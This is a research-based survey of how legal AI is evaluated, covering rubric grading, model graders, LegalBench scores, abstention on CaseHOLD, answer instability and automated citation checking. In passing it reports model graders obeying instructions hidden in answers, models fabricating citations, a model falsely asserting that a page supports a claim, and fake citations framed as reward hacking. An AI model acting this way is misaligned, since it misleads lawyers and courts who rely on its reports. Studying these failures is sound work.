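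A rubric lists what a good answer must contain. For *Mitchell*, a lawyer might require the date, the reason that moving out does not end a lease, and the citation. The rubrics that Drozdov and colleagues used for their research questions had an average of 9.4 requirements, each worth one to three points. Writing and reviewing each question took about four hours of lawyers' time.

The scorer then has to decide whether to give partial credit. A model that met each of nine requirements 85% of the time, independently, would meet all nine only 23% of the time (0.85⁹). The choice can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.8 (85.6% against 85.4%) but passed fewer questions outright (38.5% against 42.9%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked sixth of 13 with partial credit and ninth without it.

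Many of the omissions were serious, which helps justify requiring every point. About 41% of the failures involved a requirement worth three points, the weight for the most important parts of an answer. But 4.3% of all the answers met every requirement and failed only because a link was broken or led to the wrong authority, which a lawyer could often fix in a minute.

Rubrics also work badly when a question has several defensible answers. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, or penalize a candidate again for later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders follow these rules.

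### How much expert markers disagree

Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, while the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of n markers, where r is the reliability of one, is:

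n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

It reproduces the 0.96 with 17 markers and gives about 0.81 with three, so even a small panel is a much better standard than one expert.

A structured rubric also helps markers agree. In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock exam scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. The two lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) marked answers issue by issue and reached an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't show how much the rubric improved agreement.

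### Using another model as the marker

Having lawyers mark thousands of answers is expensive, so most large tests now use a language model to apply the rubric. Drozdov and colleagues compared their model grader, GPT-5.4, with three attorneys on 341 rubric items. It matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of the items, while the agreement figure for the attorneys was 83.4%.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 marks better than an attorney. According to the paper's results table, the 83.4% is how often two attorneys agreed, and a majority verdict is steadier than one person's. If pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, all three agreed on about 75% of the items, and the average attorney matched the majority on about 92%. The 92% is somewhat inflated because each attorney's vote helped form the majority.

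On whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time, close to the attorneys' 87.9%. But this check covered only 45 answers, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Other studies found that marking models can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, the marking model and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. In almost all the disagreements, the humans accepted an answer that the model rejected, often because it was correct but not specific enough. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the model accepted 62.1%, so the automatic score was about ten points too low. The marking models in the issue-by-issue study were too lenient and accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different in law. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers consultations and exam questions, agreement with three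 experts averaged only 79.4%.

A marking model that agrees with an expert on answers written by people may not agree on answers written by models. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal case solutions, compared the marking model GPT-5.4-mini with the expert who wrote the tasks. The model passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by models. The human sample was small. Most tests of legal AI mark answers written by models, so the second result matters more.

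Nagl's survey adds that marking models tend to favor long answers and can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Their verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which did not involve law, 21.2% of individual verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the same comparison. They had chosen two closely matched models, and verdicts would probably change less often if the models were further apart. Averages vary less than single verdicts, but in *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, they still varied by about as much as the gap between neighboring models in the ranking.

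### The legal warrant proposal

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that scorers judge every important claim by its "legal warrant", meaning whether the law entitles the writer to make it. A claim and its source pass only if they meet all five conditions described earlier: existence, support, applicability, currency and rank. To be applicable, a source must fit the facts and stage of the case as well as the jurisdiction.

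The last row of the ten-citation table comes close to this standard. Scorers would check only claims that could change what the user does. "You have 30 days" is such a claim, while "deadlines vary" usually isn't.

Scorers would then record whether the source supports the claim directly, by inference or only partly, contradicts it, does not address it or does not apply. A seventh label covers unsettled law. In the earlier example of an appeal against a federal agency, the 30-day rule supports a claim about ordinary civil appeals but only partly supports advice to the user, who has 60 days.

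A separate mark covers how the answer uses that support. A good reply may answer, narrow the question, ask for a fact, warn, correct a false premise or decline, and often does several of these. A reply that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for this mark, however helpful the rest is.

Errors also carry weights for the harm they could cause. The weighted error rate is:

total weight of the unsupported, overbroad or inapplicable claims ÷ total weight of all the claims

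Suppose five of the ten claims in the earlier example are about deadlines, with a weight of 5 each, and five are about background, with a weight of 1 each. The weighted error rate is 5/30, or 17%, if the five bad citations are all for background claims, and 25/30, or 83%, if they are all for deadline claims. The unweighted error rate is 50% in both cases.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions. They wrote three replies to each by hand: one stating the default rule, one refusing to answer and one giving a properly limited answer. According to their published labels, all 18 replies passed the checks that sources existed and were on topic. Thirteen passed the full warrant test, but six of those were refusals. Only seven responded appropriately. The replies were designed to show these differences, so the pilot demonstrates that the labels work but not how often real models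 fail.

The researchers consider several objections, including cost and disputes about what the law is. They answer that scorers can label disputed points as unsettled, and estimate that a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. That is at most an hour per question, whereas Drozdov and colleagues needed four hours to write and review each of theirs, so the estimate may be too low. The researchers also say the extra work would be less urgent if warrant scores rarely led to a different verdict on a model than existing scores do.

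### What LegalBench's close scores mean

Most published comparisons of models still use simpler scores. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's leaderboard for LegalBench, the collection by Guha and colleagues, with 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51%, Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.30%, and the model in 27th place scored 84.84%.

By these figures, many models are about equally good at short tasks such as classifying a contract clause, so a buyer loses little by choosing a cheaper one for such work. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.99% at about 15% of Claude Fable 5's listed price.

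The scores can't show which of the top three models is best. To distinguish 88.56% from 88.30% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 115,000 questions if the two models' results were independent. Fewer would be enough if both models answered the same questions, but a lead of 0.05 points would still mean very little.

Models with close LegalBench scores may not be equally good at legal research. Several models on the leaderboard also have scores on the research test by Drozdov and colleagues. The table shows the seven with the highest LegalBench scores. The settings may have differed between the two tests.

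| Model | LegalBench | Research questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 84.9% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.5% | 15.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 84.4% | 27.6% |

The LegalBench scores span 3 points, while the research scores span 25. GPT-5.5 passed almost twice as many research questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although it scored lower on LegalBench.

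Top scores on LegalBench have also been rising slowly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.0%, and the leader 14 months later scored only 2.5 points higher. The remaining errors may come from hard questions or from questions whose answer key is disputed or wrong, and the average score doesn't distinguish between them.

Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data included the test. LegalBench has been public since 2023, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413 questions to reduce this risk. A model's leaderboard score is also weak evidence of how well the products built on it perform. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists on the performance of widely marketed legal AI tools.

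### When the right holding is missing

A lawyer's search results may not include the right answer, whereas multiple-choice tests nearly always do. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used CaseHOLD, a set of questions from US court opinions, to test what models do when the right answer is missing.

Courts often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case held. CaseHOLD hides this statement and offers five holdings to choose from. One is the court's own, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

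Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, chosen at random, he replaced the right holding with one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements were about as similar in wording to the right holding as CaseHOLD's usual wrong options are, so they did not stand out.

He tested six language models and four decision models. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

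| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original test | Chose a holding when the right one was missing | Chose "none" when the right one was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
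| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Language | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

In one altered question, a court declined to create a remedy in hindsight and cited *In re Bernal*. All six language models chose another case's holding about late claims, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

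Accuracy on the original test was a poor predictor of how often a model chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing. pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same accuracy, but pplx-decider made this error much more often. Demir attributes the language models' behavior to the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. That explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

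Jev was the most cautious model, but it chose "none" for about one in four questions that did have a right answer. Demir's percentages imply that it needlessly rejected about 955 questions, compared with about 150 for Gemini. They also imply that Jev gave about 960 wrong citations across all the questions, hardly fewer than Gemini's 995, because it more often picked the wrong holding when the right one was available.

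An advantage of decision models is that users can adjust how cautious they are by setting how high the probability of "none" must be before the system declines to answer. When its threshold was set so that it needlessly rejected questions at the same rate as Gemini, pplx-decider recognized 57.7% of the questions that had no correct holding, up from 43.5% at its default threshold. Gemini recognized 62.2%.

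A language model's stated confidence was less informative. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding for 60% of the questions where none was right, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

### What a wrong citation costs

Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary check. Demir's formula is:

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

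A needless review is a question that the system sends to a person even though the right holding was available. One wrong citation is as bad as k needless reviews. Suppose System A produces 60 wrong citations and 20 needless reviews, and System B produces 30 wrong citations and 150 needless reviews.

| k | Cost of System A | Cost of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 |
| 4⅓ | 280 | 280 |
| 10 | 620 | 450 |

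System B avoids 30 wrong citations but requires 130 extra reviews, so it is better once k exceeds 130/30, or about 4.3. If a review takes ten minutes, avoiding each error takes about 43 minutes of extra review. A lawyer who could face a court sanction would probably spend that time, while a student collecting background reading might not.

Using the formula with the estimated totals above, Jev does better than Gemini only if a wrong citation is at least about 25 times as bad as a needless review. A better option was to accept Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. Demir reports that, on the 70% of questions he did not use to choose thresholds, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions and raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%, with an extra computing cost of about 1%. The combination does better than Gemini alone if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times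 as bad as a needless review.

Demir found no measurement of k for legal research, so his values of 1, 5 and 10 are only illustrations. The formula also omits the time people spend on justified reviews, where the right holding was missing.

For firms that can't send client material to an outside service, Demir trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to copy Jev's probabilities. Training took 90 minutes on one graphics card. The model still chose a holding in 31.2% of the questions where none was right, and it rejected every holding in 24.6% of the questions where one was right. Both rates were almost the same as Jev's, so it was overcautious too. A version trained on the correct answers wrongly rejected every holding in only 7.2% of the questions that had a right one, but it chose a holding in 38.1% of those where none was right.

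The models may have recognized some cases from training. When Demir showed them the citation without the surrounding passage, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing all the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models did not depend on recognizing the case. These checks can't rule out that the models had seen the passages in training.

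The language models in the study were all small or inexpensive, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The results therefore don't show how often a leading model that reasons at length would choose a wrong holding. Demir also used only one prompt for each type of model and one way of making the right authority unavailable. In practice, the closest case may be overruled or come from the wrong state, and a model might handle those situations better or worse.

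### Asking the same question twenty times

A single score also doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. A model summarized each case, changed the names and set out both sides' best arguments. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with settings that minimize randomness.

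Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. Most of the instability was model-specific, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three. If a model favors one party in 14 of 20 runs, two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers gave the arguments different weight, as the judges had. The models agreed with the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time, so even a stable answer did not reliably predict the outcome. A user with a close case would learn more by asking for the best argument on each side than by asking who should win.

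All three models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reached the same outcomes in every run of a simulated case. That case seems to have had a clearer answer than a split appeal, since the researchers could measure how often older models followed the law in it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 judgments twice under identical settings, and the two lists matched completely for only 30 judgments.

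Repeat runs matter for test scores too. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, so their margins of error do not include variation between runs. A model that answers correctly in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being right five times in a row, and a single run per question can't measure that consistency.

### Tidy facts and real users

Test questions usually contain the facts that matter, in a sensible order and with the legal issue made clear. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that a lawyer has already done much of the work by the time a question is in this form. Scores on such questions are therefore closer to the best a model can do than to how well it will do for someone who goes to court without a lawyer (a pro se litigant).

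In one survey, federal judges and court clerks reported that filings by litigants without lawyers often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment, lawyers and members of the public wrote claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the public's claims lower overall. The New Jersey tenant might write three paragraphs about a rude landlord and never mention the date on which the apartment was re-let.

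Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models they tested, and the models' ranking changed. With so few questions, small differences could be due to chance, and the models were old by 2026. The experiment also left out the more serious problem of missing facts. The researchers call it a starting point and draw no firm conclusions. They also claim that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, which is plausible but untested.

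Newer tests address parts of this criticism. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces a test of 19 models on 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. Part of the test is whether the models recognize that information is missing. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions written by experts for seven kinds of user, and the best model scored 75.4% in October 2026.

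Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures ran the test that comes closest to a real conversation with someone who has no lawyer. They evaluated 23 models on 252 scenarios about civil legal problems in six US states. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and a scoring model marked each conversation against a rubric written by experts. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported the results in November 2026.

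Models met 78% to 87% of the requirements for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a specific local service, such as a legal aid office. Most gave a national directory instead, which leaves the person to work out which organization serves their area. Qwen 3.8 Max ranked first overall with 76.4%, below the 80% that Vals AI had set as the standard for a dependable first contact.

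GPT-5 played the person seeking help in these conversations. It may have answered follow-up questions more clearly and completely than a worried tenant would, so the scores may still be higher than they would be with real users. The evaluation did not measure whether anyone found a lawyer or resolved a dispute.

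## Checking citations before relying on them

A free lookup can show in seconds whether a cited decision exists, but checking whether it supports the point requires reading it. AI agents can do part of that reading. In a June 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, the agent that found the most errors caught 84% of them, but 59% of its warnings were false alarms. In a document where only one citation in twenty was false, about 90% of its warnings would be false alarms.

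### Six checks in order of effort

It saves time to start with the quickest check, because a citation that fails it may need no further work.

| Check | What a free database can settle | When a paid service helps | What needs a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Most published decisions | Unpublished decisions whose only reference is a Westlaw or Lexis number | Little |
| Do the name and reference match? | Which case is at that reference | The same missing decisions | Unusual abbreviations |
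| Does the quotation appear? | Yes or no, if it has the full text | Decisions with no free text | Whether omissions change the meaning |
| Is the pincite right? | Only if the copy shows the printed page numbers | Most other cases | Which page supports a paraphrase |
| Does the decision support the point? | Nothing beyond supplying the text | Summaries that speed up the reading | The judgment itself |
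| Is it still good law, and from a relevant court? | The court and the date | How later courts have treated it | Whether that treatment affects this point |

*Is this Citation on Point?* gives an example from a real court filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003), for the words "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance. The duty to supervise is nondelegable."

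A reader can check whether a decision exists at the cited volume and page, and whether its name matches the citation. The citation of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* to page 309 of volume 217 of *Federal Rules Decisions* passes both checks. The false citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" described earlier would pass only the first, because its reference belongs to another case. A reader therefore has to look at the name of the case that a lookup returns. A mismatch can also be a typing error. One brief from before ChatGPT gave 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659.

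The citation fails the quotation check because the quoted words do not appear in the opinion. Searching for several short phrases is safer than searching for the whole quotation, since a bracket or line break can hide a match.

The general principle comes up in the *Zubulake* opinions, so the lawyer might find real support in another opinion from the same lawsuit. Deleting the quotation marks would only turn an invented quotation into an unchecked paraphrase, and the lawyer would still have to complete the remaining steps.

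To check the pincite for a paraphrase, the lawyer would read page 322 and the pages around it. Many free copies of opinions lack the printed page numbers, which makes this check harder.

A citation can pass every earlier check and still not support the claim it is cited for. A brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025) cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the point that someone suing for defamation must identify exactly what the statement was and where it came from. *Blackwell* is a real Pennsylvania decision, but it does not discuss that requirement. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes another brief, which cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect deliberate lies. The lead opinion in *Alvarez* rejects the idea that false speech is presumptively unprotected. The reader also has to check whose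 view a sentence states, since it may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of a party's argument.

**Good law and relevant court.** *Zubulake* comes from a federal trial court, so even an accurate quotation from it would be persuasive, not binding. Lawyers check how later courts have treated a case with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing it and labels their treatment. The main citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) says they are expensive because publishers hire large teams of lawyers to read new decisions. Some law libraries let visitors use them on site. For example, Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* guide lists all three as available on the library's computers.

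Paid citators also make mistakes. Paul Hellyer's 2018 study, which supplied the labels for one of the precedent tests described earlier, examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator reported negative treatment. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite all agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs. Shepard's missed or misdescribed the treatment in 33% of pairs, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. The services may have improved since 2018, but even after a clean result from one citator, it is still worth reading recent decisions on any point that could decide the case.

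### Free tools and their limits

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the organization's November guide, describes its free tools:

- **Citation Lookup** is a web page that finds the case at a given reference. It checks one citation at a time, so someone who pastes in a whole paragraph gets a result only for the first.
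- **The Citation Lookup and Verification API** lets other software check many citations at once. It covered nearly ten million citations when it launched in 2024, according to Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, and now covers more than 18 million.
- **The MCP connector** links CourtListener to an AI assistant, which can then search real cases while it works.
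- **A free citator** is still in development.

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* accepts about 50 pages of text and up to 250 citations in a single request, and its documentation describes the possible results.

| Result | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The database has a decision at that reference | Compare the case name |
| Several matches | The reference fits more than one decision | Use the name, court and year to choose |
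| Not found | The reference has a valid form but no match | Search by name, then try a paid service |
| Unknown reporter | The series of published decisions is not in the system | Look for a typing error, and suspect an invention |

The API does not look up statutes or law journals. It also skips short references such as "id.", which means "the source just cited", so it can miss a false pincite that appears only in a short reference.

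A "not found" result is easy to misread because a citation checker can also return it for real cases. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a checker that uses CourtListener. The checker correctly rejected the reviewer's invented cases, but it gave the same message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected some real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names.

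*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations in general and not only legal ones, reports that automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. This was partly because the lookup could not distinguish an invented work from one that its sources did not cover. The researchers therefore had a model with web search re-examine the citations that the lookup had not confirmed. A law office could do the same, using paid searches only for references that a free lookup can't find.

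A different difficulty for the planned citator will be that experts disagree about what counts as negative treatment. In *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025), at least two volunteers review each citation in the test set, and a third breaks ties. The project has an "Ambiguous" label for cases where they still can't agree.

### False citations planted in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can do these checks. It has 1,300 short excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. The researchers drew its five error types from mistakes in real court filings.

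| Error type | Example of a planted error | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Case name mismatch | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Incorrect pincite | 830 F.3d at 514 becomes 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
| Verbatim misquote | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
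| Content misrepresentation | A statement about particular rules becomes one about any private policies under Kansas law | 416 |

The researchers took a thousand excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and put errors in half of them. They used software to replace references, case names and page numbers, and a language model to reword quotations and change holdings. If a brief cited the same case several times, they changed a false name or reference the same way at every mention, so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing mentions.

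The other 300 excerpts are statements of holdings that models wrote for *Large Legal Fictions*, the study of legal recall described earlier. Liu and colleagues checked each one in Westlaw and found only 42 correct. Most of the misrepresented holdings in the collection are therefore errors that models actually made.

Some planted errors are less realistic. The non-existent citations combine random numbers with made-up series of reports, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Models usually invent citations in real series, so a checker could do well here by recognizing the odd abbreviation and still miss a typical fabrication. The wrong pincites can instead be too hard to detect, because an argument can run over several pages and page 511 might support the same point as page 514.

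### How GPT-5 scored 84% and 55% on the same test

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 as an agent that could look up citations, open and search opinions, and search the web. It could take at most 30 steps per excerpt and used 15.3 on average. Its recall (the share of errors it found) was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without tools, but its F1 score was only 55.0%.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a checker's flags that are real errors:

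F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Rearranging this gives the precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This matches the 40.8% in the paper's results. About 59% of the agent's flags were false alarms, so deleting everything it flagged would have removed more good material than bad.

The researchers scored individual passages, each a reference, a quotation or a stated holding. An excerpt with three errors therefore counts three times, so the scores are closer to a result per citation than per excerpt. The published percentages imply that the 390 test excerpts contained about 314 errors. GPT-5 found about 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms.

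Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, had a higher F1 score with Claude Opus 4.8, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

| Measure | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citations found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatches found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincites found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotes found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentations found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
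| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Stronger models have come out since, and some of GPT-5's mistakes look fixable. About 18 of its 49 misses happened because it ran out of steps. Another 15 came from failures such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. It also repeated a citation lookup in 40% of the excerpts, which wasted steps.

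A full brief would be harder to check than these excerpts. GPT-5 needed 15.3 steps for an average of 3.5 citations, or more than four steps per citation. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking it at the same rate would take more than 4,000 steps.

### What closed databases hide

Both agents had their lowest recall on pincites, partly because the necessary information was missing. About 20% of the opinions retrieved across all the agents had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free copies may omit them.

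The test set also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations by other means. For example, it confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, by finding a document on a government website that cited the case with the same number.

Gaps in the database account for at most 33 of GPT-5's roughly 385 false alarms. Better access would help most with pincites and with weaker models, which tend to assume that a case is invented when they can't find it.

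In the United States, the official system for federal court records charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for one search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of cases decided since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow access by AI agents, so an automatic checker can't use it.

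### When one citation in twenty is false

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, which is much higher than a careful lawyer would expect in a draft. Precision falls as false citations become rarer, even if the checker works just as well, because there are more correct citations to flag by mistake. If p is the share of citations that are false:

precision = p × recall ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

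With p at 24.6%, GPT-5's scores imply about 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations, and Claude Code's imply about 6. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 citations, of which 50 (5%) are false. That share is close to the 6.57% fabrication rate for GPT-5.1 in the ChatGPT drafting test.

| Result | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| False citations caught | 42 | 31 |
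| False citations missed | 8 | 19 |
| Correct citations flagged | 380 | 61 |
| Precision | 10% | 34% |

These estimates assume that the mix of errors stays the same and that each false alarm concerns a different citation. Two false alarms about the same citation would take less time to review than two about different ones.

With GPT-5, a person would have to review about ten flagged citations to find one real error. The work still has some value, because only 8 of the 578 unflagged citations would be false, or 1.4% instead of 5%. With Claude Code, 2% of the unflagged citations would be false, but a person would have only 92 flags to review. A firm with little time might prefer Claude Code, while a firm filing an important appeal might accept the extra reviews with GPT-5.

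A commercial checker can also produce many flags. Legal Tech Monitor describes a test in which the software company Filevine ran its own product on filings from 68 cases where judges had identified suspected AI errors. The checker flagged 38.2% of 2,073 citations for review, including 8.4% that it rated as severe problems. Every filing had at least one flag. These percentages don't show how many of the flags were right, which a buyer needs to know.

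### Real cases attached to wrong claims

Models overlook bad pincites for reasons other than missing page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* gave models the text of the cited page and tested whether they could tell if it supported the claim. The test used real citations from court opinions and briefs, some with a different case substituted and others with only the page number changed.

The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. For example, one passage quoted a decision requiring courts to analyze statements "in context", but the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which it does not.

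GPT-5 invented an explanation of this kind for about two-thirds of the page errors it missed. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that a citation is sound, unless the reader can find the words on the page. In 92% of the misses where the passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. An ordinary text search would have exposed nearly all of those errors, so it makes sense to check quotations by searching and use the model only for paraphrases.

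Telling GPT-5 to verify the page itself raised its recall on court opinions from 56% to 69%, but also raised the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged from 12% to 17%. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4% of valid citations in opinions but missed 63% of the wrong pages.

Models do better when they have a whole decision and only need to judge one claim about it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short summaries that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". A quarter are correct, half contradict the decision, and a quarter add something the decision does not contain. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

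| Model | Overall accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Absent claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Across all seven models, the models marked 15.4% of the absent claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. The hardest claims mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. Models also had some trouble detecting when a claim attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or a dissent's view to the majority.

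These scores probably overstate how well models would do on real filings. A language model wrote the claims, and the tested models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of the correct ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* reported false-alarm rates of 4% to 44% on real citations in court opinions. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the sample claims and apparently to write the test claims.

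Some of the errors are debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, which covers leaving the scene of an accident involving injury. A claim described the case in those words. The answer key marks the claim as absent because the decision doesn't use them, but many lawyers would accept it.

There were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong, so a second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes. Demir and Canbaz suggest this but did not test it.

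### What a clean result leaves unchecked

Automatic checking can examine every citation, including the routine ones that a tired reader skips. In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 found more than ten small errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as misspelled names and a wrong volume number. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen filings as they arrive and have law clerks review any flagged citations.

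When software raises no warning about a document, a lawyer may wrongly assume that the citations are sound. According to Legal Dive, a lawyer in *Gauthier v. Goodyear* told the court that he had used a feature of his AI software to check a document the software had drafted, but the feature "failed to flag the issues". In its reply, the other side then pointed out the bad citations, but he did not try to find the cases until the judge ordered him to explain.

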